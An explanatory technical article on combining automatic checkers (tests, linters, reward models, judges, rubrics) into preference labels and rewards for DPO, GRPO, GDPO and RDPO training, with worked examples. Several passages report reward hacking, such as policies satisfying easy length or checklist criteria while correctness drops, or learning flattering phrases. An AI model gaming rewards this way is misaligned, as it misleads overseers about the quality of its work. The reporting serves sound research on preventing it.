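# Combining automatic quality checks into preference labels for training language models

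## From several automatic checks to one training label

Developers train a language model in two phases. The model first learns to continue text, then learns how to answer people in a phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. The model being trained, called the policy, becomes more likely to produce answers like the marked one and less likely to produce answers like the other.

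People used to judge most candidate answers, but developers now often use automatic checkers. A checker is any procedure that scores an answer, whether a program, a rule or another language model. A developer who runs several checkers gets several scores per answer, on different scales and with different faults, but still needs one preference label for each pair of answers.

The most obvious reason to use automatic labels instead of human ones is cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including text generation. They trained three open models on both kinds of data at equal budgets. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human-labelled examples, which barely changed the models' general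 helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. A language model judged these comparisons, which may have biased them towards data labelled by a language model. However, the judge agreed with two human annotators 66 to 78 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60 percent of summarization comparisons.

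Automatic labels also save time, because without them a developer who changes the training objective would have to collect human labels again, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI*. They also wanted supervision methods that would still work once models matched or passed human ability.

### Kinds of checker

An exact program runs the candidate and checks the result. The usual example is unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. They return pass or fail, or the fraction of tests passed. Their typical fault is leniency, because a set with too few tests lets wrong code through. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, fell by up to 19 to 29 percent when it had eighty times as many tests. For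 28.5 percent of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests. Who writes the tests also matters. In the same audit, tests written by language models were defective 61.9 percent of the time, rejecting the correct patch.

Rules inspect the text of an answer without running it and return pass or fail. One rule extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with a key. Another, a linter, scans source code for style breaches and suspicious constructions. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example when the answer is "1/2" and the key has "0.5". In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers such rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers and 35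 to 58 percent of correct general science answers. Rules that test a stand-in for quality have the opposite weakness of accepting bad work, as when a linter passes tidy code that computes the wrong thing.

A reward model is a language model trained on comparisons to rate an answer's quality with a single number. The number has no upper or lower bound and no natural zero. The model's errors tend to follow surface features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models that score confident answers above hedged ones, whether or not the confidence is warranted. Longer answers also score higher, which is partly legitimate because they often contain more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a reward model can inflate the scores of a policy that writes in the style of the reward model's own base model.

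A judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. The developer can also get a probability from it by reading how likely the model is to say "A" rather than "B". Judges that check answers lean towards accepting them. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, one judge passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. Some judges have approved a response containing only a colon.

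The older complaint that judges favour long answers now holds only for some judges and tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges and found almost no such bias in any of them on one benchmark. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a different set-up with five judges and found that most favoured longer answers and one favoured shorter ones. Judges differ far more in their accuracy on hard items. On JudgeBench, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.309 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875.

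Checklists and rubrics split quality into separate questions and return the share satisfied, or a weighted average. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a judge grades each item from 0 to 100, and a program also scores the item 0 or 100 if code can check it. Errors by the judge or program carry over into the checklist score. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that marked 10.3 percent of unmet medical criteria as met and 6.8 percent of met criteria as unmet. A checklist can also omit a relevant question. In early runs of the checklist method, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the developers added an item to every list asking whether the response addressed the request directly.

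### Four programs, four checkers

Take an invented case: one programming task, four candidate programs, and four checkers.

| Program | Share of unit tests passed | Linter (1 = pass) | Reward model | Judge's grade (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 6 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 3.0 | 9 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 8 |
| D | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 |

The unit tests rank A and D at the top and C last. The reward model ranks C first and D last, and the judge ranks B first and D last. The four programs form six pairs, and for each pair at least two checkers give opposite rankings.

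Real checkers' scores differ just as much. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports scores for two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", one correct and one a jumble of fragments from several languages. A judge with a single general prompt and the checklist's program both gave each translation 100. The judge using the checklist gave the correct one 95.2 and the jumble 0, and a reward model gave them 25.5 and 0. On another prompt, which asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", the same reward model gave two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the other checkers scored them almost equally.

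### From scores to a loss

Getting from a table like this to a change in the policy takes several steps:

1. The policy, or a pool of models, writes two or more candidates for a prompt.
2. Each checker scores each candidate.
3. The developer puts the scores on one scale and combines them into a quality measure, one number per candidate.
4. The developer picks two candidates, labels the higher one preferred and the lower one rejected, and may drop the pair if the margin between their quality measures is small.
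5. Optionally, the pair receives a label weight, which makes it count for more or less in training.
6. A loss function turns the pair into an adjustment of the policy.

A single trustworthy checker makes the combining step unnecessary. For its DPO runs, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs a program that passes its tests with one that fails.

The last step rests on a model of choice named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has some hidden quality *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a comparison favours the first answer:

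$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal qualities give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers commonly fit reward models with this formula, adjusting *r* to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Under the formula, the invented reward model's scores of 3.6 for C and 1.2 for A imply a 92 percent probability that C is the better program, although C fails most of its tests.

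The older way of using preference pairs had two stages. A developer fitted a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best policy for that penalized objective equals the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then normalized, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences, so that extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

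$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad g_l = \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. Given the prompt, the policy assigns an answer probability π, and the reference assigns the same answer probability π_ref. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and β scales the difference between the two. The logistic function converts the result into a probability that the policy orders the pair as the label does, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

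At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as before and the rejected answer is e^(−3) (about 0.05) times as likely. With β = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the probability is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

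The gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change, raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l. It includes a factor that grows when the policy orders the pair contrary to the label. In the example, that factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, and it approaches 1 when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate. When checkers supply the labels, however, the factor gives a mislabelled pair the most weight where the policy had the order right. When B is preferred to A, the loss is also the same whether their quality measures differ by 0.01 or by 10.

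Reinforcement learning can skip pairs and use scores directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's score becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the answer's own score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in its group, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If the reward is 1 for passing every unit test and 0 otherwise, programs A and D get advantages of about +1 and programs B and C about −1, so B gets the same advantage as C even though it passes 90 percent of the tests and C passes 40 percent. When all answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Both routes remain in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026),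 on a family of Japanese and English models, describes supervised training followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

### Calibration

Some checkers report a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right. Calibration is how closely that estimate matches how often the verdicts are actually right. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 80 percent confidence and 80 of them match trusted labels (labels from a person or an exact check), the judge is calibrated at that level. If only 62 match, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Calibration is different from accuracy. For example, a judge that tosses a coin and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for labelling.

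### How automatic labels developed

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used their judge's confidence as a label from the start. They gave the judge a conversation, two replies, and one of sixteen written principles picked at random, then asked it a multiple-choice question about which reply was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to the two options became a soft label, which is the probability that one reply is better instead of a yes or no. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and trained the policy against that model.

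Soft labels worked much better than yes-or-no ones, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because they were well calibrated. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its written reasoning settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 100 percent. Limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent improved the result. With too much training, the policy still picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

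A year later, in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used several questions instead of one. For each of 63,967 instructions, they collected answers from four models drawn from a pool of seventeen and asked GPT-4 to grade the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The grades yielded 340,025 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another. Guessing would score 33 percent, because ties counted as a third option. A reward model trained on the average of the four grades predicted human choices correctly 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for one trained on a single overall grade. This difference is weak evidence for splitting quality into aspects, because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when grading the aspects but only one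 at a time when giving the overall grade.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more elaborate pipeline for producing a set of reward models. It starts with a modest number of "gold" pairs that people verified. A group of language models then labels more pairs, called "silver", with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the developers pool the models' repeated votes. They train a reward model on the silver pairs, test it on the gold pairs, find unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong, and send them for labelling. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

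A second stage filters tens of millions of existing public pairs without further human work. A pair stays if the reward model gives its existing label a probability above 0.5; otherwise, the language models' judgments determine whether it stays. A separate reward model, fitted only to human-verified pairs, filters the data further. This process kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. Adding rejected pairs back with their labels reversed raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

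The gains came mostly from human annotation. In tests on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result with their unaided labels. Annotators added only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two answers, but 3.2 when they also had written guidance, a search engine and language models to help them check facts and run code.

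## Putting unlike scores on one scale and combining them

A developer who adds up the four checkers' scores for the invented programs gets 13.9 for B, 13.0 for C, 8.2 for A and 7.4 for D. C comes second although it fails 60 percent of its tests, and D comes last although it passes every test and the linter. The judge's grades for these programs span 4 points and the test scores span only 0.6, so the tests barely affect the total.

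In a plain sum, a checker's influence depends on how much its scores vary. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting each score as the checker's mean plus its standard deviation times a standardized score. The means are the same for every candidate and drop out of any comparison, so each checker's effective weight is its standard deviation. Across the four programs, those weights are 0.25 for the tests, 0.43 for the linter, 1.30 for the reward model and 1.58 for the judge. The judge therefore counts about six times as much as the tests, a ratio nobody chose.

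*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to answer both correctly and quickly. The correctness reward was −1 or 1, and the speed reward was a finer-grained number. Correctness dominated the raw sum, so many candidates for the same prompt had nearly equal totals, which gave the model little to learn from. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them reduced the share of near-ties and made training steadier.

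### Standard scores

The usual remedy is the standard score, the same calculation that GRPO uses for its advantages: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The developer does this for each checker separately. The mean and standard deviation can come from the candidates for one prompt or from a whole dataset. Standardized within the prompt, the four programs look like this (the sums use unrounded scores):

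| Program | Tests | Linter | Reward model | Judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −1.73 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −2.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 2.88 |
| C | −1.71 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.58 | −1.27 | −1.26 | −1.25 |

The order is now B, C, D, A. D has overtaken A because the linter now has a noticeable effect on the total. That effect may be too large. A's single linter failure lowers its total by 1.73, slightly more than C loses for failing most of its tests. Standardizing gives every checker the same influence, so, like the raw sum, it involves a choice about how much to trust each one. Weights based on each checker's measured reliability can correct this, and the next section covers how to estimate them.

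Subtracting the mean doesn't change how the candidates for one prompt rank, since every candidate loses the same amount. Choosing between per-prompt and dataset-wide statistics therefore only means choosing which standard deviation to divide by. With a dataset-wide standard deviation, a point from one checker is worth the same number of points from another on every prompt. *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a simple, related method in which a short evaluation before training gives the mean of each reward, and the developers use those means to set fixed scaling factors once. Fixed factors become outdated as the policy improves, and a few extreme scores anywhere in the dataset can inflate a checker's standard deviation and reduce its influence on every other prompt.

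A within-prompt divisor adapts to each group, but it can magnify tiny differences. Suppose a judge grades four candidates 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01. The last one gets a standard score of 1.73, the same as if it alone had passed an exact check. If all four grades are identical, the standard deviation is zero, and only the small constant in GRPO's formula prevents division by zero. Within-prompt scaling also removes the overall level, so four excellent answers and four terrible ones can receive the same standard scores. The ranking doesn't change, but the margin no longer indicates whether the preferred answer is good.

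Outliers are a problem at either level. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so when all candidates but one are tied, that one accounts for half of the total absolute deviation, whether the group has four members or sixteen.

### Ranks, votes and probabilities

Ranking needs no divisor because it keeps only the order of the scores. Suppose each checker gives the four programs from 1 point for the worst to 4 for the best, and tied programs share the average of their points. B then totals 12, C totals 11, and A and D tie at 8.5. A quantile ranks a score against a larger reference set, for example by recording that it beats 90 percent of the scores in a dataset. With either method, an outlier can no longer dominate, but a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring scores counts as much as a difference of 10. Pass-or-fail checkers cause large blocks of ties, and the developer has to choose how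 to score the ties.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that discards a reward model's numbers and trains only on the order of candidates within a group. The rationale is that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order is trustworthy, and a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality between some answers and no difference between others. This slightly overstates the problem, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between two answers' scores on the same prompt gives the probability that one is preferred to the other. A developer can measure whether a particular reward model's gaps match observed preferences.

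Cut-offs turn each score into a vote. Suppose a program earns one vote each for passing all its tests, passing the linter, getting a reward-model score above 2 and getting a grade of at least 7. B and C then tie on three votes, D has two and A has one. Lowering the first cut-off to 90 percent of tests gives B a fourth vote and the win. Votes are easy to explain and limit the effect of outliers, but the ranking depends on where the cut-offs are set, and a score just above a cut-off counts the same as a perfect one.

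In *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared voting with two methods that also use the strength of each verdict. They trained three judges to choose between two written descriptions of the emotions in a video. Each judge's margin was the difference between the log-likelihoods of its two possible answers. Before averaging the margins across judges, they divided each one by the standard deviation of that judge's margins over the evaluation set. They did not subtract the mean, because a margin of zero means no preference, and shifting the margins would reverse some verdicts.

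| Method | Weighted F1, average of two test sets |
|---|---|
| Average of scaled margins | 80.23% |
| Best single judge | 79.40% |
| Average of raw margins | 79.31% |
| Majority vote | 78.47% |

Weighted F1 measures correct classification by combining precision and recall for each possible answer. The two weaker judges scored 75.92 and 76.77 percent, and they could overrule the strongest in a majority vote. Averaging raw margins did no better than using the best judge alone, while averaging scaled margins did better by 0.9 points. This gain is small, equal to roughly eight of the 894 pairs in the test sets. Huang and colleagues call their method calibrated fusion, but it uses no labels and does not measure how often a margin of a given size is right.

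Calibration in that stricter sense needs trusted labels. A developer collects candidates whose correctness is known, finds how often those with a given score are right, and replaces the score with that frequency. A 0.8 from the reward model then means the same as a 0.8 from the judge, which no other method here achieves. If a checker's scores are unrelated to correctness, every candidate gets the same probability and the checker has no effect on the comparison, whereas standardizing would give its noise full influence. The conversion can fail on candidates unlike the labelled ones, and a policy in training produces such candidates all the time. The converted probability is also least certain for extreme scores, because they are rare in most labelled samples.

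### GDPO: scaling each reward before adding

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards commonly add the rewards together and then standardize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that doing it in this order loses information.

With two candidates and two pass-or-fail checks, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the candidates' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better candidate passes both checks in the second case. With only two candidates, the advantages are the same whenever the totals differ and are both zero when the totals are equal, so the six possible combinations of totals produce only two distinct sets of advantages. (The values would be −1 and 1 if calculated as in the table of standard scores, but Liu and colleagues divide by one less than the number of candidates when computing the standard deviation.)

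GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverses the order. For candidate *j* and reward *k*:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the candidates for one prompt, and w_k is the developer's weight for the reward. In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41, because each check contributes 0.71. A final step standardizes the sums over the whole training batch:

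$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}}) + \epsilon}$$

This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it. It doesn't change the order of candidates within a prompt, so only the per-reward scaling matters to someone who just wants preference pairs.

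With equal weights, GDPO does no better than GRPO in another example where Liu and colleagues say it should recover a signal that GRPO loses. One check passes only the first two of three candidates and the other passes only the third, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every candidate an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same, because each candidate's standard scores on the two checks are equal and opposite and cancel when added.

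GRPO and GDPO give different results when two checks score candidates in nearly opposite ways. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards pull in opposite directions, the standard deviation of their total can shrink towards zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. For example, if one candidate scores 1 and 0 on the two checks and the other scores 0 and 1.01, their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO assigns advantages of ±0.71, as it would for a large gap, while GDPO assigns both candidates zero.

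In experiments, GDPO mostly beat GRPO by modest amounts. On a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and format, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 percent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It formatted 80.7 percent of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. A model twice the size reached 40.9 percent accuracy with GDPO and 39.2 percent with GRPO. The seemingly easier fix of dropping the division by the standard deviation left the smaller model producing no correctly formatted output.

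The largest gap between GDPO and GRPO was in mathematics, where training rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4 percent after GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. Before this training, it had scored 29.8 percent, with 91.5 percent of its responses over the limit. GDPO cut that share to 6.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not make the model better at mathematics on this test. In several other comparisons, such as a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, GRPO matched or slightly outperformed GDPO.

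In a second test, reported in *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generation model on a checklist score for following the prompt and on a reward model that mainly reflects visual appeal. Training on the reward model alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8 percent but lowered the reward model's score by 2.5 percent. Combining the two through GDPO raised the reward model's score by 3.5 percent and the checklist score by 10.5 percent, more than training on the checklist alone did.

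### Outliers and overlapping rewards

GDPO has the same weaknesses as the standard score. If one candidate's score stands apart from the rest of its group, that candidate accounts for half the training signal for that reward. GDPO also adds rewards as though each carried separate information. Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan developed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), which addresses both problems.

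Its scaling step, magnitude-aware quantile normalization, is a compromise between ranks and standard scores. It sorts a group's scores for one reward and compresses the gap between each pair of neighbours:

$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta \, \sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

The scale σ_global is the interquartile range of that reward over the whole batch (the width of the middle half of its scores), and β sets the strength of the compression. The method then places the candidates along a line from 0 to 1 in proportion to these gaps. Finally, it converts each position to the corresponding value of a normal distribution, so that all rewards have similar ranges.

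For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 50, with βσ_global equal to 1, the gap between 3 and 50 takes up 96 percent of the range before compression and 74 percent after, and the three lower scores stay clearly apart. Plain ranks would have made all the gaps equal. The method still handles near-constant groups poorly. Positions depend on each gap's share of the group's total, so if the only gap in a group is 0.01, it still fills the whole range.

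The second step, whitening, is meant to avoid counting the same information twice when two rewards largely rise and fall together. RDPO keeps a running estimate of Σ, the covariance matrix of the scaled rewards, which records how each reward varies and how each pair varies together. It multiplies each candidate's vector of scaled rewards, A, by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the rewards roughly uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and then adds them up.

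With only two rewards this does less than it seems to. If they have equal variance and correlation ρ, whitening and adding gives

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

which is the plain sum times a constant. The order of the candidates cannot change. Three of RDPO's four task types (mathematics, code and instruction-following) use exactly two rewards, so there whitening mainly changes how strongly one task counts against another. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adds its own correlation-based step to GDPO, notes a similar limit: once GDPO has equalized the variances, the addition can amount to a common change of scale.

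With three rewards, whitening does shift the weights. If two are exact copies and the third is independent, a plain sum counts the copied reward twice, and whitening only reduces this to 1.41 times. A correlation also doesn't show why two checkers agree. They may both be detecting real quality, or they may be making the same mistake, which the section on shared errors discusses.

RDPO's results are mixed. On a smaller model, it scored 83.6 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with GDPO's 78.6, and it also led on coding and mathematics. On a creative-writing benchmark, it scored 21.5, below GDPO's 24.0 and well below the model's 30.1 before training. The two steps seem to interact badly there, since quantile scaling alone gave 27.5 and whitening alone gave 25.2. On the full-sized model, LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 89.0 on the same creative-writing benchmark, above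 GRPO's 82.5, but slightly lower than GRPO on some coding and science tests. That larger run had no GDPO comparison, so the gain may come entirely from scaling each reward separately rather than from the quantiles or the whitening.

### Weighted sums in practice

Once the scores are on one scale, the default way to combine them is a weighted sum, as in the following three designs.

The checklist method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averages scores at two levels. For each checklist item, it averages 25 grades from the judge to reduce noise, then averages the result with the program's verdict if there is one. It then takes a weighted mean across items, using importance weights that a language model assigned when it wrote the checklist. The answer with the higher final score becomes the preferred one for DPO.

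A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained this way satisfied every constraint on 75.3 percent of prompts in the FollowBench benchmark, up from 71.4 percent before training. Training with programs alone gave 73.6 percent, and training with the judge alone gave 73.8. Combining them helped most on constraints about content, where the combination scored 66.4 percent and each source alone scored below the original model's 60.0. But when training started from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, leaving the programs out gave better results on almost every measure.

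The results against reward models are more mixed than the title suggests. Training on the scores of a Skywork reward model lowered the FollowBench figure to 69.5 percent, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it beat training on the checklist's scores by 44.8 to 36.2. The Skywork model was also much better than the checklist at predicting which answer people prefer. A checker's accuracy at predicting preferences is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels will be in training.

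Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added correctness checks to a reward model called ArmoRM. Their system first has a language model decide which checks a prompt calls for. The factuality check lists the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence on those claims and scores each answer. The instruction check extracts constraints such as a length limit, writes a short program for each one and runs it. The final score is

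$$r = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, a_i is the result of check *i*, and all the weights are 1.0. As the four programs showed, equal weights do not mean equal influence, and the score that varies most between two answers will usually decide between them.

The combination picked the better answer 72.5 percent of the time on average over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5 percent for ArmoRM alone. The improvement came from the checking procedures rather than from simply averaging in another score. When Peng and colleagues replaced both procedures with a direct score from the same language model, accuracy on their instruction-following benchmark fell from 75.5 to 58.8 percent. Selecting the appropriate check for each benchmark by hand also raised accuracy by about two to four points.

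They then used the combined score to label DPO pairs, this time using open models for the checks. When the answers were sampled from the policy, training on ArmoRM's labels lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 54.8 to 51.6 percent, while training on the combined labels raised it to 55.3. On IFEval, the model trained on the combined labels scored 58.2 percent, compared with 52.7 for the one trained on ArmoRM's. When other models had written the answers, the results were closer, and training on ArmoRM's labels gave better scores on three of seven tests.

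Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning on medical and science questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question with a reference answer in view, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, a judge marks each criterion c_j as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is

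$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls. Dividing by the total weight makes questions with long and short rubrics comparable. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. In a separate test, the category labels did not help, as training without them scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench and training with them scored 37.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini both judged answers during training and graded the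 final HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have looked better than it was. The GPQA result is less affected by this problem because its questions have fixed correct options.

### When a high score buys off a failure

A weighted sum lets any criterion compensate for any other. In one of the medical examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that omits the safe dose but meets every other criterion still earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81 percent.

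For a single label this may do little harm, since a competing answer with the right dose would score higher. In training, however, the policy can learn to get most of its reward from the easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as reward hacking and proposes grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only when it meets every criterion in the group. In the GDPO experiments, the length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness, and within about 100 training steps the 1.5-billion-parameter model had nearly perfect length scores while its correctness had dropped.

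Lowering the weight of the easy reward worked poorly. When Liu and colleagues cut the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to short responses that were also correct worked better. With GDPO, this condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, compared with 55.4 percent before training, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

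Such a condition is a form of gate. In its strictest form a gate multiplies the whole score by zero when a required check fails. *CARE* (2026) writes this as

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_k s_k$$

where r is the ordinary rubric score and each s_k is 1 or 0 for a check against a known way of cheating. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a more graded rule, which sets the reward to zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two are only partly met. RDPO has a softer version still. When the rubric score falls below 0.5, the reward model's score cannot exceed it, so fluent writing cannot hide a failure on the task.

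A gate depends on the accuracy of its check. Program B fails a tenth of its tests, but if those tests are defective, as tests written by language models often are, a gate may discard the best program. On hard prompts, every candidate may fail, in which case every score is zero and the group yields neither a preference pair nor a training signal.

Multiplying all the scores, or taking their geometric mean, gives every checker a veto, since a single zero makes the overall score zero. Above zero, a high score can still compensate for a low one. For example, 0.9 and 0.4 multiply to 0.36, the same as 0.6 and 0.6. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it ignores everything about the candidate except its worst score. It also relies heavily on the common scale, because it compares one checker's 0.4 directly with another's 0.5.

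*FACES* (2026), which studies systems that give emotional support in conversation, compared these rules without training on them. It scored candidates on five dimensions. Critical failures made up 2.4 percent of the top quarter of candidates under a weighted sum, but none of the top quarter under the geometric mean, the minimum or a gate. Some candidates did well on cognitive signals but poorly on the strategy or outcome of the conversation. The average reward for this group was 103 percent of the overall mean under the weighted sum and 28 percent under the gate. The gate still allowed some critical failures to be chosen within individual prompts.

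A strict priority order, also called lexicographic, ranks candidates by the most important checker and uses the next one only to break ties. It needs no common scale because it never compares one checker's scores with another's. *CONCUR* (2026) applies a priority order directly to the scores of each pair of responses. If the most important checker gives continuous scores, ties almost never occur, so the other checkers have almost no effect unless the developer rounds the scores or treats small differences as ties.

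Some methods with this name do not follow a true priority order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas using nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of criteria it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7. The second idea ranks higher even though it meets fewer primary criteria.

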